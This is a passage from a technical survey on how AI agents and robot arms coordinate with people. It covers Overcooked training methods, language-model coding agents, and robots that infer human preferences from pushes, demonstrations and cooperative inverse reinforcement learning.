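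The new agent's behaviour suited people better. People stood still for much of each game, which a self-play agent rarely encounters during training but an agent trained with untrained partners encounters often. People also used both pots about equally, as the new agent did, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

This is the strongest reply to the claim that a cooperating machine must learn from people, but the comparison was uneven. Strouse and colleagues built their human model from five recorded games per kitchen, about a third as many as Carroll's team had, and used half of that data for the practice partner. The experiment shows that 96 varied artificial partners are better to train with than one crude imitation of a person. It doesn't show that human data is useless. The agent trained with the imitation did better with people than the self-play agent did (p < 0.001), and Strouse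 and colleagues suggest combining human-like play with a variety of partners.

### Varied kitchens instead of varied partners

Jha and colleagues ran the experiment that Carroll's team had proposed. Their agent practised only with itself, but in a kitchen that changed from game to game. A program generated the kitchens by rearranging the pots, onions, plates and serving counters, with up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ possible arrangements. The researchers excluded the five original kitchens from training.

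The methods differ in what they hold fixed. If S(π, p, k) is the average score when agent π works with partner p in kitchen k, each method looks for the π that maximises one of the following:

| Method | Quantity to maximise |
|---|---|
| Self-play | S(π, π, k) in one kitchen |
| Practice with a human model h | S(π, h, k) in one kitchen |
| Fictitious Co-Play | average of S(π, p, k) over many partners p, in one kitchen |
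| Cross-environment training | average of S(π, π, k) over many kitchens k |

Jha and colleagues argue that training in many kitchens prepares an agent for new partners because an agent that faces a new kitchen each time has to learn the task itself. It can't rely on a memorised sequence of moves, such as going to the third square from the left, as an agent trained in one kitchen can, so a partner with unfamiliar habits causes it less trouble. In 100 newly generated kitchens, agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play in a single kitchen scored zero.

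Eighty people played with the agents, half in the Coordination Ring kitchen and half in Counter Circuit. The cross-environment agent had never trained in either kitchen, but it scored significantly higher with people than a Fictitious Co-Play agent that had (p < 0.001). It scored lower than an agent trained with E3T, a method that adds random actions to the partner's play during training and uses a separate network to predict the partner's actions. The E3T agent had trained in the test kitchens, so we can't attribute its higher score to the prediction alone.

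People nevertheless rated the cross-environment agent higher than E3T, and it collided with them least. The researchers suggest that it lost points by getting out of people's way and following their strategy even when it was poor.

A team's score also doesn't always show how much the person is adapting. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) reports that people working with an artificial partner in Overcooked increasingly left the onions to it and delivered the dishes themselves, with no visible change in the score.

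### A model of the partner or a robust habit

None of these agents has a hand-written model of what people want. They might still have learned an implicit human model, meaning that they gather information about a particular partner during the game and act on it. Or they might just respond sensibly to whatever state the kitchen is in, regardless of who their partner is.

Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, found strong evidence for the habit. They trained ten agents by ordinary self-play, in which each agent practises only with itself, then tested each with the others. They trained another ten the same way, but started their practice games from situations that had come up when different agents played together.

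| Kitchen | Self-play agent with itself | Self-play agent with another | Agent with varied starts, with another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

Most of the loss in the last three kitchens disappeared, although the agents had learned nothing about any partner's intentions. This revives the explanation that Carroll's team had thought unlikely. But the varied starting situations came from games among the same agents the researchers later tested, so the agents had already encountered the kinds of problems their partners would cause.

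The first two rows also show that testing machines only with each other can be misleading. Self-play agents lost almost nothing with an unfamiliar agent in Cramped Room. But Gessler and colleagues found that when Carroll's trained agents worked with people there, just leaving plates on several counters could stop the agents from making progress.

An experiment in Coordination Ring also suggests that broad experience helps an agent work with people. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) asked whether their agent did well with 25 people because it shared a human convention or because it had seen more situations. Of 5,000 situations from these games, 2,349 clearly matched a particular convention. No convention stood out in the rest, so a lucky match with people's habits is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

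A robust habit is not enough when one cook knows something the other doesn't. In the kitchens that Gessler and colleagues designed, the recipe changes, and in some only one cook can see it. The other must infer it from their partner's behaviour or from a signal. In one such kitchen, agents trained with varied starting situations averaged 156 points when paired with copies of themselves and −17 when paired with each other. Fictitious Co-Play agents averaged 46 with each other in the same kitchen, and 6 in a kitchen where the cooks had to agree on the meaning of their signals during the game.

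*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for an implicit human model. Their agent practised with varied partners in varied kitchens and also had to predict the kitchen's state one step ahead. Since that state depends partly on the partner's move, the agent has to anticipate the partner to predict well.

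In games with 73 people, this agent scored significantly higher than five other agents, including those trained with Fictitious Co-Play or on varied kitchens alone. The participants also rated it the most adaptable. The comparison did not include E3T, which had scored highest with people in the earlier study.

Zhang and colleagues then examined the agent's internal memory. A simple classifier could use it to identify whether an artificial partner was at an early, middle or late stage of training, and became more accurate as the game went on. It couldn't do this with the memory of an agent trained only on varied kitchens. When people played, the same classifier's estimate of their skill loosely matched how experienced they said they were. The agent also predicted people's movements better than chance.

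A partner's skill affects the state of the kitchen, for example by leaving a row of pots empty, so the classifier might have been detecting that state instead of an estimate of the partner. The researchers therefore compared the agent's choices in identical situations with different partners. In one situation, the upper pot needs one more onion and the nearer pot needs two. With a well-trained partner, the agent puts its onion in the nearer pot and leaves the partner to add the last one. With a beginner, it tends to use the upper pot so that at least one soup starts cooking. In all five original kitchens, the agent's choices depended on the partner's level of training more than chance would explain (p < 0.001).

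So this agent seems to keep a rough estimate of its partner from one moment to the next and act on it. Zhang and colleagues found that the estimate captured a partner's general skill but not what that partner was about to do, and they don't yet fully understand why the prediction task helps.

### Language models as partners and as models of people

A large language model has learned a great deal about people from text, so it might supply the knowledge of partners that other agents get from practice. But *Collab-Overcooked* (2025) found that language-model agents collaborated worse as a task went on, and attributed this to a bias towards the early steps of a sequence and increasing difficulty keeping track of what had already happened. Language models can also be too slow. In the version of the game in *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework for Real-time Simultaneous Human-AI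 Collaboration* (2025), a step lasts a quarter of a second and beef burns if nobody takes it off the heat, so a model that reasons at length before each move will fall behind.

Newer models can avoid both problems by writing a program before the game that then plays on its own. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave language models the rules and two hours to write a program that would play well with unknown partners. The models could test a program in practice games, but not with the partners it would meet later, and the program played the real games without a language model.

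The researchers tested the programs in six of the kitchens with hidden recipes. The best of four earlier methods had averaged between 6 and 112 points with an unfamiliar partner, depending on the kitchen. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 in separate sessions averaged between 130 and 218 when paired with each other. Many of the programs explicitly modelled their partner. They signalled a convention, detected when the partner wasn't following it and tried to establish another. Fable also wrote alternative partners to check that its program could work with them.

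Programs by different language models also worked well together, although models trained on similar text may coordinate more easily with each other than with a person. Chirra and colleagues didn't test the programs with people. Their closest test was in Hanabi, with bots trained on more than 147,000 games played by people. Fable's programs averaged 19.3 out of 25 with these bots, close to the best earlier method's 19.7.

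The language models had a much clearer advantage when people's conventions were available in writing. Another Hanabi bot follows conventions published by human players. The best earlier method averaged 5.6 with this bot. Fable's programs averaged 14.9 when Fable wasn't given the conventions and 20.3 when it was, close to the 21.1 that the bot scored with a copy of itself. Chirra and colleagues warn against taking any of these results as evidence that the programs would work safely or effectively with people in the real world.

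*Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) does include games with people. Its method turns a language model's reasoning into a decision tree that predicts what the person will do next and chooses the agent's action accordingly. For example, when a soup is ready and the tree predicts that the person will serve it, the agent starts on the onions for the next one. The full version had the highest average score with people in all five kitchens tested. A version that made predictions without explicitly basing its actions on them came second, and one without predictions came last, though not every difference was statistically significant. Unlike the comparison with E3T, this comparison kept the rest of the method similar, so it is fairly direct evidence that predicting the partner helps.

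A robot can use a language model instead of the noisily rational formula. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) describes a robot that builds a structure with a person whose target it can't see. For each possible target, a language model generates plausible actions for a person with that target. The robot compares these with what the person has done and updates its belief, much as it would for the mug and the plate. The robot therefore doesn't have to work out the best behaviour for every possible target. But it still chooses from a list of targets, so it could make the same mistake as the robot that had left the kettle off its list. Its probabilities also depend on the actions the language model generates, which may not match what people in that room do.

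A robot must also recognise what people are doing before it can reason about why. *Seeing is Believing (and Predicting)* (2025) uses models trained on both images and text to predict the next actions of several people from an observer's viewpoint. Each prediction is a verb and an object, such as "open" and "drawer". In Overcooked, the software gives the agent everyone's exact position and what they are holding. A robot in a real kitchen has to work this out from its cameras, so good scores in the game are weak evidence of how well it would predict people there.

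### What "must model people" can mean

An agent can learn to work with strangers without engineers writing down people's goals or collecting recordings of their behaviour, so Dragan's claim that robots need a model of people is too strong if it means that engineers must do either. But the agent's designers still make assumptions about people when they choose its practice partners. In Fictitious Co-Play, separately trained partners stand in for people with different habits, and partly trained ones stand in for people with less skill. A partly trained partner is a little like a noisily rational person with a low β, since both often choose well but make many mistakes. Because these assumptions are in the agent's training rather than its software, they are harder to inspect.

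In Overcooked, an agent that can see everything relevant in the kitchen may need only a good policy for responding to what it sees. But if its partner has seen a recipe that the agent hasn't, or may not come back with the last onion, the agent needs to estimate what the partner knows or will do. This estimate doesn't have to be a reward function. Even a rough numerical estimate of the partner's skill can change which pot the agent should fill.

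None of this work addresses what the person wants, because the game sets the goal in advance. Every practice partner is training to serve the soups that earn points, and Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a known, fixed reward and doesn't infer people's preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes, where a person who dislikes onions starts making tomato soup. The Fictitious Co-Play agent ignores this and adds onions to the pot, and the mixed soup earns no points. The agent had trained with many partners of different habits and skill levels, but none of them preferred tomatoes.

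## A robot arm that learns from being pushed

In Overcooked the game sets the reward, but a robot in someone's kitchen has to find out what that person wants. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a mug from a cabinet to the table, so high that the mug would break if it slipped. The person at the table can push the arm down.

Roboticists have traditionally treated a push like this as a disturbance. Some arms stop when they detect one, and others go limp so that the person can move them freely. The most common method, impedance control, makes the arm behave as if a spring connected it to its planned path. The motors apply

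u_R = K(q_R − q) + B(q̇_R − q̇)

where q is the arm's actual position, q_R is its planned position and the dots mark speeds. K sets the stiffness of the spring and B damps its motion. The arm gives way to a push, which helps keep people safe, but goes back to its plan as soon as they let go. To keep the mug low, the person has to hold the arm down all the way to the table.

In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) argued that people usually push a robot on purpose, because it is doing something wrong. The arm had chosen the best path according to its reward function. If somebody had to push it off that path, the reward function was probably mistaken, and the push is evidence about what it should have been.

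### From a push to a new reward

The robot scores a path by θ · Φ(path). For each feature, such as height above the table or closeness to a person, Φ gives the total along the path and θ gives the weight. Bajcsy and colleagues assume that the person knows the right weights, is noisily rational and dislikes effort.

Applying Bayes' rule exactly would mean working out how the rest of the task would go under every possible θ, while the person's hand is still on the arm. The researchers therefore simplified the problem. The robot bends its planned path in the direction of the push, keeping the two ends fixed and letting the bend fade out smoothly on either side. It treats the bent path as the one the person would have liked, compares the features of the two paths and updates its weights:

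θ ← θ + α(Φ(pushed) − Φ(planned))

It then plans the rest of the task again with the new weights.

Suppose the push lowers the total height from 5 to 3, and α is 0.1. The weight on height moves from 0 to 0.1 × (3 − 5) = −0.2. Height now reduces the robot's reward, so it favors lower paths. Suppose the planned path has a length penalty of 1 and a total height of 5, while a lower path has a length penalty of 1.5 and a total height of 2. Before the push, the two paths score −1 and −1.5, and the robot takes the high one. Afterwards they score −2 and −1.9, and it takes the low one. A push half as large would have moved the weight to only −0.1. The scores would then be −1.5 and −1.7, and the robot would keep carrying the mug along the high path until the person pushed again.

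The rule comes from an approximate version of Bayes' rule. The logarithm of the pushed path's probability rises with θ · (Φ(pushed) − Φ(planned)). The robot starts with a bell-shaped belief about θ, centred on its initial weights, with variance α. In the example, the most probable weight is −0.2, which maximises −2θ − θ²/(2 × 0.1). So α represents the robot's initial uncertainty. A robot nearly certain of its original weights would hardly change them after the same push.

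Instead of learning a reward from a push, the robot could just follow the bent path. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, compared the two approaches in a simulation where a person wanted the robot to carry coffee around a laptop. The robot that learned a reward avoided the laptop on its own after four corrections, while the robot that only bent its path needed more. A learned reward also carries over to things the person hasn't corrected yet, so a robot pushed away from one obstacle will keep further from the next one too.

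The simplifications limit what the robot can learn. It keeps a single best guess about θ instead of a full belief, and it never acts just to learn more, as Sadigh's car did when it nudged towards a driver. It also models only the shape of the path, so it can't learn that somebody wants it to slow down at a particular point.

### Ten people and a cup

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method with ten people from the Berkeley community, all with technical backgrounds, and a seven-jointed arm that carried a cup. In one task the arm tilted the cup, in another it carried the cup too high, and in a third it passed over a laptop. Participants did each task twice with the learning robot and twice with a robot that used only impedance control.

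The researchers couldn't observe what each person wanted, so they chose the goal themselves. They showed participants the arm's original path and the desired one, and asked them to get the arm to follow the desired path with as little pushing as possible.

With the learning robot, participants used significantly less force and spent less time pushing during the 15-second movement, and the cup's path came closer to the desired one (p < 0.0001 for each). On seven-point scales, they rated the learning robot 5.1 for understanding what they wanted and 4.8 for collaboration, compared with 1.7 and 1.8 for the other robot. They did not find the learning robot any more predictable, and one participant said that after a hard enough push, "it would seem to fall into another mode".

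The results show that people can teach a robot a known preference by pushing it, which takes much less work than holding it in place. But the task gave the robot little opportunity to misunderstand, because it already had the relevant feature and had only one weight to learn.

### One push, several features

Somebody who pushes an arm down often also twists it a little. Suppose the push that lowers the total height from 5 to 3 also raises the total tilt of the cup from 0 to 1. The update rule gives height a weight of −0.2, as before, and tilt a weight of +0.1. The robot now prefers to tilt the coffee, and the person has to push it again to correct a preference they didn't mean to teach. The researchers call this unintended learning.

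In 2018, Bajcsy and colleagues proposed a remedy in which the robot assumes that the person meant to change one thing, and updates only the weight on the feature that changed most. This requires all the features to be on a common scale. In the example, height changed by 2 and tilt by 1, so the robot changes the weight on height and leaves the weight on tilt alone. The person can correct a different feature with the next push. The robot can still choose the wrong feature. If the push had accidentally tilted the cup more than it lowered it, the robot would have changed only the weight on tilt.

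Losey and colleagues first tested the rule on a simulated person who wanted the cup lower but tended to also pull it towards themselves. This person had to correct the robot at an average of 5.24 time steps when the robot updated every feature, and 3.56 when it updated one at a time.

Twelve people then used both versions on the real arm. When the cup's height and angle both started out wrong, the robot that updated one feature at a time ended up with significantly more accurate weights (p < 0.0001). When only the height was wrong, that robot was better at leaving the angle alone, but its learned path was further from the right height than when it updated everything (p < 0.001). In both tasks it made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants felt less need to undo what it had learned. However, they did not push with less force or for less time.

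So the rule seems to help most when people have several things to correct and can correct them one at a time. The researchers also told participants which rule the robot was using, which may have led them to push more selectively than a new owner would.

### Wanting something the robot has no feature for

Updating one feature at a time still works only if the right feature is on the robot's list. Suppose the robot tracks height above the table but not distance from people. Someone pushes the arm away from their body, and the arm happens to dip. Height is the only feature the robot can use to explain the push, so it learns to stay low. This is the same mistake as with the missing kettle. Keeping a full belief over θ would not help, because the robot could still only weigh the explanations it already has.

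Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, detect the problem by checking whether the push was an efficient way to get the change the robot observed. Somebody who wants the arm lower will push it straight down. If they pushed mostly sideways, they probably wanted something else. The robot calculates u*, the gentlest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push, u_H. From the difference it estimates the rationality parameter:

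β = k / (2(‖u_H‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here k is the number of directions in which the person can push, and ‖u‖² is the squared strength of the push.

For example, suppose a push can go in two directions, down and sideways, so k is 2, and lowering the arm by the observed amount takes a downward push of 3. If a person pushes 3 down and 0.5 sideways, the squared strength of the push is 9.25, when 9 would have been enough, so β is 2/(2 × 0.25) = 4. If the person instead pushes 4 sideways, with the same downward push, the squared strength is 25 and β is 2/(2 × 16), or about 0.06. Both pushes lower the arm equally, and the robot would learn the same thing from each under the original update rule.

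A low β could just mean that the person is clumsy, so the robot needs to know what values to expect. Bobu and colleagues had 12 people make single corrections to a known goal, then calculated β with and without the relevant feature on the robot's list. The estimates were significantly higher when the feature was there (p = 0.0017). From these data, the robot can work out a probability w that one of its known features explains a new push, and scale its learning accordingly:

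θ ← θ + α · w · (Φ(pushed) − Φ(planned))

If w is 0.1 in the original example, the weight on height moves to −0.02 instead of −0.2.

In a second experiment, 12 people corrected the arm in four tasks. For two of the tasks, the researchers had removed the relevant feature from the robot's list. In those two, the robot that scaled its learning followed paths significantly closer to the desired ones than a robot that learned fully from every push (p = 0.001). When the feature was available, the two did not differ significantly. Participants noticed less unintended learning in the robot that scaled its learning, but they did not think it was better at doing the task as they wanted. This makes sense because a robot that ignores a push it can't explain avoids learning something false but still hasn't learned what the person wants.

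*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to complete demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm through the whole movement. The robot has time to calculate afterwards, so it can keep a joint belief over θ and β. The researchers fix the overall size of θ so that it can't trade off against β the way the scores at the counter did.

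The robot had three features: efficiency, height above the table and closeness to a laptop. After a perfect demonstration of keeping the cup low, it settled on the right weights and the highest available β. After a real person demonstrated the same thing, it settled on the right weights with a somewhat lower β. The robot had no feature for distance from a person's body, so after a perfect demonstration of keeping the cup away from somebody, its belief spread almost evenly over all the weights at the lowest values of β. The robot could then stop and ask what the person meant, or carry on with its old weights.

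This test catches only feedback that looks inefficient. If a person pushes the arm straight down because it is blocking their view of the television, the push is an efficient way to lower the arm, so β is high and the robot learns a preference about height. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and expect it to get worse as robots consider more features, since some combination of features will then explain nearly any single push. The robot would need more varied feedback to discover that no combination explains all of it.

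In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2021), Bobu, Dragan and two colleagues had the robot learn the missing feature from "feature traces" provided by a person. To teach the robot about the laptop, the person starts with the arm above the laptop, where the feature is strongest, and guides the arm away to where the feature no longer matters. A neural network then learns a function whose value falls along each trace. A few traces can be enough, and the person doesn't have to demonstrate the whole task, but they do need to know that a feature is missing and how to isolate it.

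### Feedback as a choice from a set

Pushes, demonstrations and feature traces look like different kinds of evidence. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, fit many kinds of feedback into one rule. The person picks an option c from a set C, each option corresponds to some robot behaviour ψ(c), and the person is noisily rational about which one to pick:

P(c | θ, C) = exp(β · R(ψ(c); θ)) / Σ exp(β · R(ψ(c′); θ))

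The sum covers every option c′ in C. For a demonstration, C contains all the paths the person could have shown. For a push, C contains all the pushes they could have made, and ψ bends the robot's path according to the push. When a person says which of two movements they prefer, C contains those two movements. Even an order to shut down is a choice between stopping the robot and letting it continue.

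The robot has to guess which options are in C, and a wrong guess can mislead it even if it understands the person's goals and noise perfectly. Suppose the arm's path has a total height of 5, and the person pushes it down to 4. The robot considers two rewards. Under "the lower the better", heights of 5, 4 and 3 score −5, −4 and −3. Under "about 4 is right", they score −1, 0 and −1. The robot initially treats the two rewards as equally likely, sets β = 1, and assumes that the person could have chosen any of the three heights. The probability of choosing 4 is 0.24 under the first reward and 0.58 under the second, so the robot becomes 70 per cent sure that the person wants the cup at about 4.

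But suppose the person is sitting down and can't push the arm any lower than 4. Then the only options were 5 and 4, and 4 has a probability of 0.73 under both rewards. So the push was no evidence either way, and the robot should have stayed at 50 per cent. If it had assumed a more rational person, with β = 3, the same mistake would have made it 95 per cent sure. The robot's list already includes every reward the person might have, so adding features would not fix the error.

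Mehta and Losey argue in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) that a robot can combine several kinds of feedback in this way only if it has prior information about the tasks a person might have in mind. But a person teaching an arm something new may want it to do a task that nobody told it about.

Three papers from 2026 present methods meant to get clearer evidence from people. In one, people are asked to focus on a particular feature. In another, they can change the scene instead of the robot's path. In the third, the robot also learns from when they choose to step in.

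### Asking about a neglected feature

A person who demonstrates how to carry coffee may keep the cup upright every time but pass the laptop at 10 centimetres in one demonstration and 50 in the next. They may not care about the laptop, or they may have been too busy with the cup to think about it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, published in May, represent this by giving each feature its own rationality parameter:

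P(path | θ, β) ∝ exp(Σ β_i θ_i Φ_i(path))

The demonstrations depend only on the product β_i θ_i. A strong preference (−2) with little attention (0.05) produces the same behaviour as a weak preference (−0.1) with full attention (1). More demonstrations of the same kind can't distinguish these two cases.

The researchers' robot therefore looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, after a language model has removed those unlikely to matter for the task, such as distance from a fork. It compares each feature's variation with what simulated demonstrators produce when they attend to the feature and when they ignore it. The robot then names the neglected feature, for instance by stating that it is uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations. When it learns from the combined set, it relies on the new demonstrations for the feature it asked about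 and the old ones for the rest.

In simulation, a person gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features, then up to five more. The robot generally recovered the true reward faster when it asked about the features it had identified than when it asked about random ones, and it did nearly as well as if it had always asked about the right features.

Twelve people then taught a real arm in three conditions. The robot asked for demonstrations without explanation, showed its current behaviour first, or named the feature it was unsure about. On a scale where 1 is the full range from worst to best, the quality of the paths selected using the learned reward rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature. It fell by 0.018 when the robot gave no explanation and by 0.016 when the robot showed its behaviour.

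The improvement is small and came largely from how the robot used the demonstrations. When the researchers gave old and new demonstrations equal weight, quality fell by 0.017 even when the robot had named the feature. When they applied the special weighting in all three conditions, the conditions no longer differed significantly. But that weighting is justified only if the robot has information about what the person was attending to, and naming the feature provides that information. People who heard the explanation mostly said they had focused on the right feature, while those who watched the robot's behaviour often misidentified the problem.

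Naming the feature did not significantly reduce participants' workload. Five people preferred it, five preferred watching the robot first, and two preferred no guidance. The study also did not test the hardest parts of the problem. The robot always named the right feature, and the researchers had told participants to care about all four features, so none of them could answer that the laptop didn't matter.

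### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

When someone drags a robot arm away from a laptop, they also change the arm's posture, the length of its path and its distance from everything else on the table. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, October 2026), the person instead rearranges the scene until the arm's original movement is acceptable. The arm replays the same path, so its own motion doesn't change, and only the object that moved can explain why the movement is now acceptable.

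The method extends feature traces to include ones in which an object moves. The researchers compared the original feature-learning network with several new ones. Their "relational" network describes each object by its position relative to the robot's hand, so moving the laptop left looks the same as moving the hand right. Their graph networks also represent how objects relate to each other.

In the first test, the robot had to learn not to pass over a laptop. All the networks could learn this from traces that moved the arm, but only the relational network learned it consistently from both kinds of trace. In the second test, a harmless cup stood beside the laptop. From traces that moved the arm, every network learned to avoid the area around both objects. When the traces moved the laptop away from the cup, the relational network learned that only the laptop mattered. The original network did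 not, and the graph networks learned to avoid too wide an area.

In the third test, the preference was for the robot to avoid the laptop when carrying an open cup, but not when carrying a closed one. The traces moved the arm, and extra traces showed that the arm's position didn't matter when the cup was closed. The original network had no information about the cup, so it learned the same thing for both. The graph networks had close to zero error with the closed cup.

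Ngui and colleagues made all the traces themselves and have not yet tested the method with users. Their experiments show that scene edits contain information that pushes lack, at least when the editor knows what the robot needs to learn. In an ordinary kitchen, a person who moves a laptop may be protecting it from the robot, or may just want to use it. The robot would have to know which reason applied before it could learn from the move.

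### What the moment of stepping in reveals

A person who watches an arm for several seconds before grabbing it has chosen, at every earlier moment, to let it carry on. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, November 2026) uses this period as evidence. Its data included 876 corrections from 120 people who had supervised an arm picking up and placing objects.

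The researchers turned each correction into a series of comparisons. After the person stepped in, the corrected path should be better than the one the robot had planned. They assumed that the robot's behaviour had been getting steadily worse in the person's view before the correction, so each moment in that period should have a lower value than the one before. They also tried a version in which the behaviour improves up to a peak and then gets worse. They trained a neural network to assign values that agreed with the comparisons.

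Nobody can observe what a person values from moment to moment, so Wang and Fitzgerald tested the learned values on two other tasks: inferring where the person wanted the object to go and predicting how soon they would step in. In the initial comparison of methods, values learned by comparing the corrected paths point by point with the robot's plan did best at inferring the goal. Values learned from the steady decline before the correction did best at predicting its timing, with an average error of 0.94 seconds against 1.18. The version with a peak did worse than the steady decline on both tasks.

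A model that combined the two sources did about as well as the better one on each task, and its performance held up on people whose corrections it had never seen. Shuffling the order of its values over time made its predictions of when people would step in significantly worse. This suggests that the model had detected a real build-up to the correction and was not just reacting to low values.

The tests are easier than a robot's job would be. Every recording ended in a correction, so the model had to predict how soon the person would act, but not whether they would act. Training also included the true goal locations, so the goal test is weaker evidence that the learned values reflect what people want. The researchers have not yet used these values to control a robot.

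Timing is also more ambiguous than a push. Somebody may let an arm carry on because they are happy with it, are looking at their phone, or expect it to correct itself. If the robot assumes that the person was always watching and free to intervene, it will mistake inattention for approval.

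## A helper that is not told the goal

Bajcsy's robot arm learned from pushes that people made to correct the task it was doing. Someone who knows that a robot is learning may also show it things that don't help with the current task. When teaching it to make coffee, for example, they might show it where the spare beans are, or what to do about a pot that has sat too long on the hotplate.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined value alignment as a game in which the person can teach the robot. They saw two faults in the simpler plan, in which a robot uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer a person's reward function and then adopts it. First, a robot that adopted the reward behind somebody's morning routine would try to get coffee for itself instead of for the person. Second, inverse reinforcement learning assumes that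 the person does the task efficiently, as if alone, which is often a poor way to teach it.

### One reward, known to one player

Like the two-player game in Dragan's paper, the assistance game has states x, actions u_H and u_R, and reward parameters θ, but both players have the same reward function, r(x, u_H, u_R; θ). The full definition adds:

- a set Θ of possible θs, each describing something the human might want;
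- the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions;
- the starting probability of each state and each θ, which both players know;
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

At the start, θ is drawn at random, and only the human sees it. The human and the robot then act step by step, each seeing the state and the other's actions. Both try to maximize the same total reward, but the robot never sees the reward.

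Economists study a related problem, in which an employer sets pay so that employees with desires of their own will serve the employer's interests. A robot has no such desires unless its designers build them in. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore treat misalignment as purely a lack of information, because designers who could write down the right reward function could install it. Since the human and the robot share a reward, the robot gains by finding out what the human wants, and the human gains by revealing it. Teaching, asking and learning can all increase the shared reward, so they don't need to be rewarded separately.

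Cooperative games in which each player has private information are usually very hard to solve, because each player's plan depends on everything the other might have seen. Here only θ is private. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a coordinator who sees everything except θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule, such as "add spinach if you want salad, and wait if you want soup". The human applies the rule, and the coordinator updates its belief about θ from the resulting action.

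This turns the game into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard problem in which a single decision-maker acts while part of the state is hidden. The number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of possible θs. The reduction also means the robot can play optimally using only the current state and its belief about θ, without remembering the whole history.

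The problem is still large because the coordinator has to choose among rules, and with three human actions and ten possible θs there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, of them at every step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes this exponential factor by using the fact that the human already knows everything relevant. Its method also works for humans who are not perfectly rational.

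The solution is the best a human and a robot could do if they agreed on their policies before the human learned θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a person to follow such an agreement.

### Paperclips and staples

The main example is a game of two turns. A person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The reward for p paperclips and q staples is θp + (1 − θ)q, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The robot starts out treating every value of θ as equally likely.

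Suppose θ is 0.49, so a paperclip is worth 0.49 and a staple 0.51. On their own turn, the person does best by making two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects people to do their best will conclude that θ is below 0.5. It then does best by maximising reward for the average of the θ values it still considers possible, which is 0.25. At that value, 90 staples would be worth 67.5, while 50 staples and 50 paperclips would be worth 50, so the robot makes 90 staples.

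| The person makes | Worth | Robot's estimate of θ | The robot makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 0.25 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

A person who makes one of each gives up 0.02 on their own turn and gains 4.10 on the robot's. Two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ), which is less than the 51 from starting with one of each whenever θ is above 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, one of each remains the better demonstration until θ reaches 51/92, or about 0.554. Someone who cared only about their own turn wouldn't make one of each unless θ was exactly 0.5.

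Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared the two kinds of demonstration in a simulated navigation task. A simulated person steered a robot around a grid where some areas were worth more than others. The robot inferred a reward function from the path, then had to collect reward by itself from a random starting square. An expert demonstrator went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned where that was and little else. An instructive demonstrator chose the path that maximised

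θ · φ(path) − η‖φ_θ − φ(path)‖²

Here φ(path) is the total of each feature along the path, φ_θ is the total the robot would expect from someone with that θ, and η sets the weight on teaching. In the illustrated example, this demonstrator visited both good areas. Across 500 random reward functions, the robot lost significantly less reward after instructive demonstrations than after expert ones (p < 0.0001).

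The robot also did best when it assumed a moderate amount of noise in the demonstrations. It learned nothing if it assumed they were random. If it assumed they were perfect, many reward functions predicted the same path, so the teacher could not show it which one was correct. No people took part, and the simulated teacher had an exact model of how the robot would interpret each path, which a human teacher would have to guess.

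### A robot that expects to be taught

The robot in these examples took the person's behaviour at face value, and the person allowed for that. A robot that expects teaching can get more out of the same action. Linguists call it pragmatic interpretation when a listener asks why a speaker chose these words over others, and Fisac and colleagues gave a robot the same habit in their 2017 paper on value alignment. They assume that the human is noisily rational about the success of the team:

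P(u_H | x, b, u_R; θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(x, b, u_H, u_R; θ))

Q is the most reward the team can expect from this point on. Unlike the scores in the mug and plate example, it depends on b, the robot's belief about θ, so an action scores higher if it gives the robot useful information. The robot uses the same formula to interpret the action, but its interpretation affects how well the team will do, and so affects Q. The solution is a pair of policies in which the human's choices and the robot's interpretations are consistent with each other. The researchers found it by working backwards from the end of the task.

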